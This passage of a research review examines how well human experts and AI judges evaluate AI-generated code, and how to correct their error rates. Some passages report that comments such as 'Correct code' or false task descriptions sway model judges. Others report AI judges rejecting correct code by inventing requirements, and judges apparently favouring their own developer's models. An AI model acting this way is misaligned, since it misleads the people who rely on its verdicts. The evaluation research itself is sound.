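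Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree with him, but if he is even roughly right, AI has made these developers much faster, unlike the developers it slowed down in 2025.

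Errors in self-reports can affect AI companies' risk assessments as well as purchasing decisions, because the companies use staff surveys to assess risk. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

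Developers can also like a tool without thinking it saves much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,898 engineers were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour, apparently per week. The two answers were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.34). Treating satisfaction as a claim about speed would overstate how much time these engineers thought Copilot saved them.

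Sometimes developers underestimate the saving. In an early experiment with Copilot, developers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with AI were 56% faster. According to *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), they underestimated how much it had helped. The task was small, self-contained and probably similar to a lot of code in the model's training data, whereas METR's developers were changing large projects they knew well. Perhaps people guess a moderate saving whatever the task, which would make them underrate AI where it helps a lot and overrate it where it doesn't. Two experiments can't establish that, but if it's true, more developers will underestimate the tools as they improve.

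## What experience changes: experts and novices compared

How much a model helps also depends on the user's experience, because people who already know how to do a job have less to gain from help with it. An expert and a beginner can therefore describe the same tool differently and both be right. Studies that compare experience levels have mostly measured how well people work with a model's help, or how highly they rate it. Few have measured how accurately people judge its output, which the false acceptance rate *a* and the false rejection rate *r* describe.

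### Working with a model's help

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Analysts do it to study malware or find vulnerabilities. It is slow, partly because compiling usually removes the comments and most function and variable names. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, February 2026) reports an experiment with 24 experts and 24 novices in reverse engineering.

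Each participant analysed two programs of 26 functions, one with a language model's help and one without, in a random arrangement. They could read the programs but not run them. The model (GPT-4o unless the participant picked another) could summarise a function, suggest names, look for vulnerabilities or answer questions. Participants then explained in writing how someone could read a protected file, and two researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8. The rate of understanding was the score divided by the minutes taken.

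With the model, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, a gain of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. Their rate was then statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate, whether or not the experts used the model. The experts' own gain was small and not statistically significant. With only 24 people in each group, the study could still have missed a fair-sized gap. The measure also favors speed, since someone who scores 2 points in ten minutes has a higher rate than someone who scores all 8 in an hour. So the novices may have matched the experts' pace without understanding the programs as thoroughly. The novices also varied a lot. When people used the model, novices had five of the ten highest rates and nine of the ten lowest.

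Participants classified themselves as experts or novices. The experts reported an average of six years' experience and the novices two, and the experts' explanations scored higher (4.79 against 3.12), so the labels reflected some real difference between the groups. The paper presents those scores as results from sessions without the model, but they match its averages for all sessions, with and without the model.

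With the model, the experts got through four functions that implement standard algorithms much faster, but spent much longer on two with custom logic.

It also misled three participants who asked it to look for vulnerabilities in one of the programs. It reported a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory) that didn't exist. All three included the flaw in their explanations, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions concerned. According to the paper's introduction, such false reports harmed some experts, but the results don't show whether these three were experts. At least one expert recognised that a different report was false.

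People who used the vulnerability search more had lower scores (a correlation of −0.35), although those who were already confused may have been more likely to use it. Overall, ten of the 48 explanations written with the model contained a misunderstanding, the same number as among the 48 written without it.

Basque and colleagues also conclude that experts overestimated how useful some of the model's features were, because the experts thought the features helped but their performance didn't change. That conclusion may be too harsh, since the features could have saved the experts effort, which a rate of understanding doesn't measure.

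On these tasks, a novice who said the model nearly doubled their pace and an expert who said it made little difference would both have been roughly right. METR's 2025 trial fits the same pattern, since AI slowed developers more on tasks in which they rated themselves experienced. Senior engineers who are less enthusiastic about a tool than their junior colleagues may be describing their own work accurately.

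### How experience affects ratings

In *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues had ten programmers, five with one year of experience and five with three, rate models' explanations of faults in beginners' programs. The groups were only two years apart in experience, yet this is the comparison people most easily mistake for one between experts and novices. The raters had the correct code and didn't know that models had written the explanations. The one-year group gave higher ratings for readability, usefulness, conciseness, relevance and accuracy. The three-year group distinguished more sharply between commercial and open models, especially on conciseness and relevance.

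Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to critical thinking that develops with experience. But neither group was expert, and with five people in each, one or two generous raters could have produced the gap. All the explanations came from cases where the model had found the fault, so the higher ratings may have been the more accurate ones. An explanation can also be more useful to someone with one year of experience, though its accuracy shouldn't depend on the reader.

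Several surveys also find more trust among less experienced people. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) cites one in which students early in their degrees trusted AI assistants more than those further along. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that research programmers with less than about four years of experience had more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more experience had less. However, self-confidence grows with experience, so this difference could appear even if everyone had the same opinion of AI.

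In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), 48 respondents rated programming with and without AI. Those with less than five years' experience rated the two about equally, while those with five or more rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower. About half of the difference between the groups arose because the more experienced programmers rated programming *without* AI higher than the less experienced ones did.

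Self-confidence and, apparently, experience matter less when reviewers compare AI-written changes with other people's. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, neither development experience nor code-review experience predicted how much less respondents initially trusted AI-written pull requests than human-written ones.

Experience may affect how developers see AI's role more than whether they use it. In a survey of 3,380 developers, Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025, *From Teacher to Colleague*) found that experience didn't predict who had adopted AI. Less experienced developers mostly saw it as a teacher, whereas experienced ones were more likely to see it as a junior colleague or a content generator, or to give it no role. Seeing a model as a junior colleague probably encourages developers to check its code, but it may also lead them to assume the model will struggle with whatever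 a junior would find hard.

Even if experts rate models lower than novices do, that doesn't show whose ratings are more accurate. In an invented example, a novice and an expert each reject 20% of correct code, but the novice accepts 50% of wrong code and the expert accepts 30%. Each rates a model by the share of its code they accept. If the model is right half the time, the novice rates it at 65% and the expert at 55%, so the expert is closer. If it is right 90% of the time, the ratings are 77% and 75%. The expert still makes fewer mistakes but underrates the model slightly more, because the novice's missed bugs offset more of the correct code that both reject.

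Ratings also don't reliably predict what people do, so a group that reports more trust in AI may not accept more of its output. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) tested programmers' skill in Python and then gave them faulty code with either Python's own error messages or versions rewritten by a model. The programmers found the rewritten messages easier to read, but didn't fix significantly more bugs or fix them faster. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people who saw the most detailed explanations of an AI's review reported the most trust but rejected more of its recommendations.

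### How experience affects accuracy

Beginners can fail to judge code simply because they can't read it. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. In each of five tasks, a student read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs, then read a model's code for it and predicted what that code would actually return. Half the code was faulty, and the researchers had warned the students that it might be.

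The students got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the code, and they did much worse when the code was faulty. Of the 32 students, 29 gave the *intended* result at least once for code that returned something else. Zi and colleagues suspect that the students trusted the machine too much. But 18 of the students reported seeing Python features they didn't know, and readers who can't follow the code may rely on the description instead. The experiment didn't include human-written code, which could have distinguished between these explanations.

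Predicting output is also harder than noticing that something is wrong. Half of the students said they had seen code that looked wrong but couldn't work out what it would return, so they might have rejected some faulty code they failed to trace. Lack of knowledge can make a beginner too suspicious. One student thought a function was wrong because it called itself, which is a standard technique.

Zi and colleagues didn't test any experts. Experienced programmers would know the Python features that these students struggled with, but they too sometimes misread code as the program they expect. In Adelson's experiment, experts did worse than novices on questions about how code worked.

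People with intermediate knowledge may be especially prone to rejecting correct code. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who doubted correct suggestions for tasks they knew but weren't fluent in, such as connecting a program to a MySQL database. They often wanted outside confirmation before trusting the AI. The study was exploratory, so it doesn't report how often developers made this mistake.

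In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical authorisation flaw (a mistake in how a program controls what each user may do) that more senior participants missed. The paper concludes that security knowledge and deliberate checking habits mattered more than seniority. This is a single case, but it makes sense, since someone can build web pages for years without learning how attackers get around access checks.

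Larger experiments also had mixed results. Experience didn't predict accuracy in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who rated themselves as advanced in Python fixed far more hidden bugs than beginners did. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, expertise made no significant difference to how much AI code people adopted. All of that code was correct, though, so the experiment couldn't show whether experts would have adopted less wrong code than novices.

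### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies probably disagree partly because they sampled programmers at different career stages. Between a first programming course and a few years' practice, people learn to read ordinary code, run it and interpret the result. Beginners who haven't learned this will miss errors that almost any professional could find. The difference between five and fifteen years' experience is likely to be smaller and more specialised. A study that includes beginners can therefore find a large effect of experience while a study of working programmers finds none.

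How much experience helps also depends on the task. Skill at devising tests, for example, helps only people who can run the code. In the reverse-engineering experiment, the model supplied much of what the novices lacked, such as the ability to recognise a standard algorithm. It would help a novice less in judging whether a patch suits a particular project, because that often depends on things nobody has written down.

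Years in the trade are also a poor measure of experience with AI. At the company where Gai and colleagues ran their experiment, only engineers who hadn't adopted the AI assistant clearly rated a code author lower for using AI. But familiarity with models doesn't necessarily improve results. In the reverse-engineering experiment, people who often used models for such work queried them less (20 times per program, compared with 35 for the others) but understood the programs no better.

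Experts may check AI-generated code more often than novices without using different methods. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), about 45% of professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and they reported checking more consistently than novices or people who aren't developers. Among the research programmers in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, checking methods hardly varied with experience, and the most common was running the code. Checking more often with the same methods will catch some careless mistakes but may not catch errors that those methods miss.

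### When experience produces good intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the successes of experts such as firefighters. In 2009 they tried to settle when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings the answer back from memory. Such intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues, and enough practice with good feedback to learn them.

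Nurses caring for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. They had seen the early signs in many sick babies, although at first they couldn't say what they had noticed. Political experts, by contrast, made long-term forecasts no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, because the events were too complex to predict. People can't tell from their own confidence which kind of situation they are in, because wrong intuitions can feel just as convincing as right ones.

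Reviewing model-written code only partly meets these conditions. Some cues are stable, such as a missing permission check, which is a flaw whoever wrote the code. A reviewer who learned to spot one ten years ago can still use that knowledge. Cues about where a particular model tends to fail are less durable, because engineers keep moving to new models and training can remove the signs that reviewers look for first, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that found expertise develops more readily when the things being judged don't keep changing.

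Better models also give reviewers less practice at recognizing mistakes. Suppose a reviewer checks 400 outputs before switching to a new model and notices half of the mistakes. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer sees 20 mistakes. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer sees four, which is hardly enough to learn what its mistakes look like.

Feedback is just as uneven. When a test fails, the reviewer learns of the error within minutes, but a subtle bug may appear months later, when somebody else is working on the code. A reviewer who rejects correct code often never learns that it was correct, because nobody merges it.

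Engineers can even learn the wrong lesson from the feedback they get. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and confirmed his own predictions. Similarly, an engineer who distrusts a model might rewrite its code, see that the new version works, and conclude that the rewrite was necessary, although the original might have worked too.

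Kahneman and Klein also say that professionals usually have real expertise in only some of their activities. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. A maintainer who has lived with the consequences of merging code for ten years has had good conditions for learning what fits the project, but much worse ones for learning how the newest model will do on its next task. The maintainer has also had almost no feedback about how much time the model saves.

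A profession may not meet the conditions in all of its work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which draws on the same research to argue for expert evaluation of AI, suggests that important tasks in legal reasoning and intelligence analysis may qualify. But court judges and intelligence analysts are both on Shanteau's list of occupations in which experienced people performed poorly.

These conditions apply to intuition, so they matter most for quick verdicts, such as approving a change after skimming it, and much less when an engineer traces the code or runs a well-chosen test.

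### Senior engineers as a group

The evidence doesn't show that senior engineers generally overrate or underrate models, and most of it comes from people who aren't senior. Even the reverse-engineering experts averaged six years' experience, and half of the programmers in the experiment by Li and colleagues had three years or less.

Studies with more experienced people don't test whether senior reviewers accept less of the wrong AI-written code, or more of the correct code, than junior reviewers do. METR studied maintainers without a junior group for comparison, and the developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues reviewed human-written code. Butler and colleagues compared senior and junior reviewers, but only on their ratings.

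## Ways to get more accurate expert judgements

A team can change how its reviewers work more quickly than it can change how much experience they have. Most of the methods researchers have tried reduce only one kind of error, and some do so by increasing the other kind.

### Hiding the source

If reviewers don't know who wrote a change, they can't be swayed by labels about its source or by the author's job title. This is easy to arrange when someone copies the changes into a private repository first, as METR did for its maintainers. But reviewers lose information that seems to have helped the students in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. So hiding the source suits comparisons between models better than everyday review, where reviewers must decide how much checking a change needs.

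*GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, is a large example of blind judging (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations, including software development. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation. For those 220, experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with a professional's work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

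Removing the names didn't fully hide the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers left these signs in because removing them would have meant editing the work. Asking graders to guess the source after each verdict would show how often the blinding failed.

By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74%. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that OpenAI says little about how it instructed the graders, who may have judged superficial features instead of asking what a paying customer would want. Each task also supplies all the necessary information and allows no questions, which is rare in an office. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time now past, so a model with web access may be able to look up what happened.

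The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* also suggests that neat layout may have won votes, because Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse on plain text than on formatted files. This evidence is weak, since the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the formatted ones.

A ranking also doesn't show whether either piece of work is good enough to use. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker, and they called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Counting every loss as unusable work would therefore underrate GPT-5.

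### Using several reviewers

A second opinion helps most when errors are random. To measure how often GDPval's graders agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with scores *H*₁ and *H*₂ is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. The average was 71%, while two graders who picked a winner by flipping coins would average 50%. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found almost the same raw agreement (71.4%) among experts comparing research reports. That came to only 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

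Raters agree more when the questions are narrower. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters decided whether work met specific pass-or-fail criteria and agreed 99.8% of the time. Written guidelines may help too. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), Crupi, Tufano and colleagues gave nine raters detailed instructions for scoring summaries of code. The raters' agreement on whether summaries of Java code covered what the code does was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.2 in an older dataset. The older dataset had different summaries and raters, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the guidelines. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters may all miss the same bug.

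How a team combines its reviewers' verdicts matters as much as how many reviewers it has. Suppose three reviewers each accept 40% of wrong code and reject 10% of correct code, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 10% |
| The majority of three decides | 35% | 3% |
| All three must accept | 6% | 27% |

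A majority vote removes most of the false rejections but few of the false acceptances. When most people miss an error, a majority vote is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer is. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, only 10% of participants caught the faulty postcondition for `common`, and a majority of three such people would catch it about 3% of the time. Requiring all three to accept would let through more than the 6% shown in the table, because real reviewers share assumptions.

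It is probably better to have three reviewers work alone and then check every objection together. If one reviewer can show an input on which the code fails, the objection stands even if the other two approved the code. The drawback is the time this takes. GDPval's graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess a task for the first time, and a professional took about 404 minutes to do the task itself. At that rate, three reviewers would spend 327 minutes between them, nearly as long as doing the work.

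### Mixing in code that is known to be right or wrong

None of these methods shows how accurate a particular reviewer is. To find out, a team can slip in code it knows to be correct or wrong and count the reviewer's mistakes. METR's merged human patches served as known good code, but METR had no matching set of known bad patches.

Suppose that a reviewer accepts 20 of 50 wrong programs and rejects 5 of 50 correct ones. The false acceptance rate *a* is then 0.4 and the false rejection rate *r* is 0.1. The reviewer also accepts 65 of 100 new outputs from a model, so the observed rating *q* is 0.65. Solving the rating formula, *q* = (1 − *r*)*p* + *a*(1 − *p*), for the true share of correct outputs gives

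*p* = (*q* − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*) = (0.65 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.4) = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

The reviewer rated the model at 65%, but the best estimate is that it was right half the time. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The formula corrects the model's overall rating but can't show which of the 65 accepted outputs are wrong.

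The known code has to be labelled correctly, which can be difficult. Before using CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 Java and Python problems, Crupi and colleagues checked its tests. The benchmark's own reference solution failed the tests for 59 problems. An empty function passed for nine Java problems, and a function that only returned a dummy value such as zero passed for another 18 problems. The planted code should also look like the rest, since reviewers who recognise a test item may check it more carefully than usual.

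### Why the correction can be unreliable

The formula divides by 1 − *r* − *a*, which measures how well the reviewer tells correct code from wrong code. For the reviewer in the example, this value is 0.5, so a one-point error in the observed rating becomes a two-point error in the estimate. With the rates from the postcondition study by Kaufman and colleagues, it is 0.23, and a one-point error becomes an error of more than four points. If *a* + *r* equals 1, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

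The error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected estimate, which in the notation used here is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₀ + *p*²*r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (1 − *a* − *r*)²

where *n* is the number of new outputs, *m*₀ the number of known wrong programs and *m*₁ the number of known correct ones. For the reviewer above, the 95% interval around the estimate of 50% runs from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 1,000 known programs, even with unlimited new outputs. At ten minutes each, that is roughly 170 hours of review.

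The formula also shows that known correct code is much more useful than known wrong code for rating a model that is right 98% of the time. The term for *a* is multiplied by (1 − *p*)², which is tiny for such a model, so uncertainty about *a* hardly affects its rating. Correct code is also easy to find, while finding 50 wrong outputs would mean searching about 2,500. A team that wants to know how many dangerous bugs its reviewers let through still has to measure *a*.

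Lee and colleagues show that the correction works even when the known programs and the model's output contain different shares of correct code, as long as *a* and *r* stay the same. These rates often change with a new model. Suppose the reviewer switches to a model that is right 80% of the time but makes subtler mistakes, so that *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.7. The reviewer accepts 86% of its outputs, and correcting with the old rates gives 92%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 86%. So the team has to measure the error rates again for each model, using that model's own mistakes. An estimate above 100% can be a sign that the rates are out of date.

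A reviewer who reports no faults may have missed them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the fault patterns in the work of agents handling transactions. When a judge like that reports no faults, the true fault rate could still be high, because the faults may be of kinds it never notices. Only an independent check by people can show whether the rate is high.

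### Running the code and looking for failures first

Running code mainly reduces false acceptances, and only if the reviewer picks an input that exposes the bug. Kaufman and colleagues found that people seldom look for a counterexample until they suspect an error, so a team could require reviewers to try one input that might break the code before they approve it. The reviewer would write down the input and the correct output before running the code. Writing the output first matters because some programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues ran a test that exposed the bug but didn't recognise the failure. Neither experiment compared reviewers who had to do this with reviewers who didn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

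The same rule can reduce false rejections if reviewers who call code wrong must give an input on which it fails. The best evidence that this would help comes from AI judges. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. In nearly half, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving a case that anyone could check. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Jin and Chen propose running both the original code and the judge's "fix" against tests, and counting an objection only if the tests support it.

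The rule doesn't suit complaints about readability or fit with the project, and some real faults, such as two payments colliding, are hard to reproduce on demand. Setting up the environment can also take longer than reading the change. GDPval's automated grader could run only Python, so OpenAI excluded three of the five published software development tasks from automated grading.

### Recording probabilities

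A yes-or-no verdict doesn't record the reviewer's doubts. Suppose a reviewer thinks each of ten patches is 70% likely to be correct, and seven of them are. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reviewer accepts all ten and overrates the model by 30 percentage points. If the reviewer gives probabilities instead, they average 70%, which matches the share of patches that are correct.

An engineer's probability estimate is useful only if it tracks whether the code is correct. The participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so averaging their probabilities would have helped little. A team can check its engineers' estimates by squaring the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting a correct patch as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and then averaging the results. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the patch is correct and 0.49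 if it isn't, so lower averages are better. The known programs provide the outcomes. Feedback may not be enough to improve calibration, though, since it hardly changed participants' confidence in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Critiques written by a model

Another way to help reviewers is to give them a model's list of possible faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors did, but it also invented some. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

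Professional reviewers have benefited less. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, some of the 29 developers began with an AI-written review. They found more minor problems than those who worked alone, but they didn't find more of the serious problems or save time. They also concentrated on the lines the AI had flagged and searched less elsewhere. Reviewing the code before reading the AI's review should limit that effect, though the experiment didn't test this order.

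*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises a trial by Olewicki and colleagues in real reviews at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft, with 59 reviewers and 587 patches. The reviewers accepted only 8.1% of the model's comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They accepted about 18% of the comments on refactoring but about 5% of those on what the code did. Reviewers spent a median of 43 seconds per patch dealing with the comments, which is little time even given how few they accepted, and the accepted comments led to changes about as often as human comments did. It isn't clear from the summary whether the rejected comments were wrong, so the reviewers may have rejected some that were right.

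### Models as judges

Replacing the engineer with a model makes judging much cheaper, but the model still accepts some wrong code and rejects some correct code. Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge Java and Python functions, most of them written by the same models. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would overrate any model that is right less than about 64% of the time. It was stricter on Python, accepting 35% of the wrong functions and rejecting 54% of the correct ones.

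Surface features also change the models' verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge contest programs written by people, half of them correct. They then altered the programs without changing what the code did. The table shows how adding a comment affected GPT-4o's verdicts on the C++ programs.

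| Comment in the code | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Programs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 11% | 66% |
| "Correct code" | 51% | 5% | 73% |
| A false description of the task | 26% | 33% | 46% |

When there was no comment, GPT-4o's error rates were almost the same as those of the invented reviewer above. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false acceptance rate on C++ from 21% to 33%, even though it made the programs harder to read. Telling the judges to write test cases first didn't eliminate these biases.

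More elaborate instructions can make an AI judge too strict. Jin and Chen tested GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller open models on pairs of correct and faulty functions. When they asked GPT-4o for only a yes or no, it rejected 26.2% of the correct functions from HumanEval. When they also asked it to explain and fix any fault, it rejected 73.2%. The longer prompt prevented four false acceptances but caused 77 more false rejections. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate rose much less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. But asking for an explanation but no fix made one of the small models more lenient on the same functions.

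Judging which of two answers a developer would prefer is no easier. The 13 AI judges tested by Mittal and colleagues included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the best matched developers' choices at a rate only 6% to 18% above chance. Many verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites a more favourable study, in which some judges' scores correlated fairly well with people's, but the results varied by task.

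Current models are stronger, and recent results suggest that how the question is asked matters a great deal. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini) compared work on GDPval tasks and agreed with each other only 72% to 77% of the time. In *MKA*, an AI judge given specific pass-or-fail criteria agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time. Neither result is specifically about code, and the second depends on someone writing good criteria.

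AI judges may also favour work by models from the same developer. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time overall, but less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

An AI judge is easier to correct than a person because it can judge 1,000 known programs quickly and cheaply. But the team must remeasure its error rates whenever the prompt changes, as GPT-4o's results show. Cheap verdicts also don't make up for a judge that can barely tell correct code from wrong code. For GPT-4-turbo on Python, *a* + *r* was 0.89, so each point of error in its rating would become about nine points in the corrected estimate.
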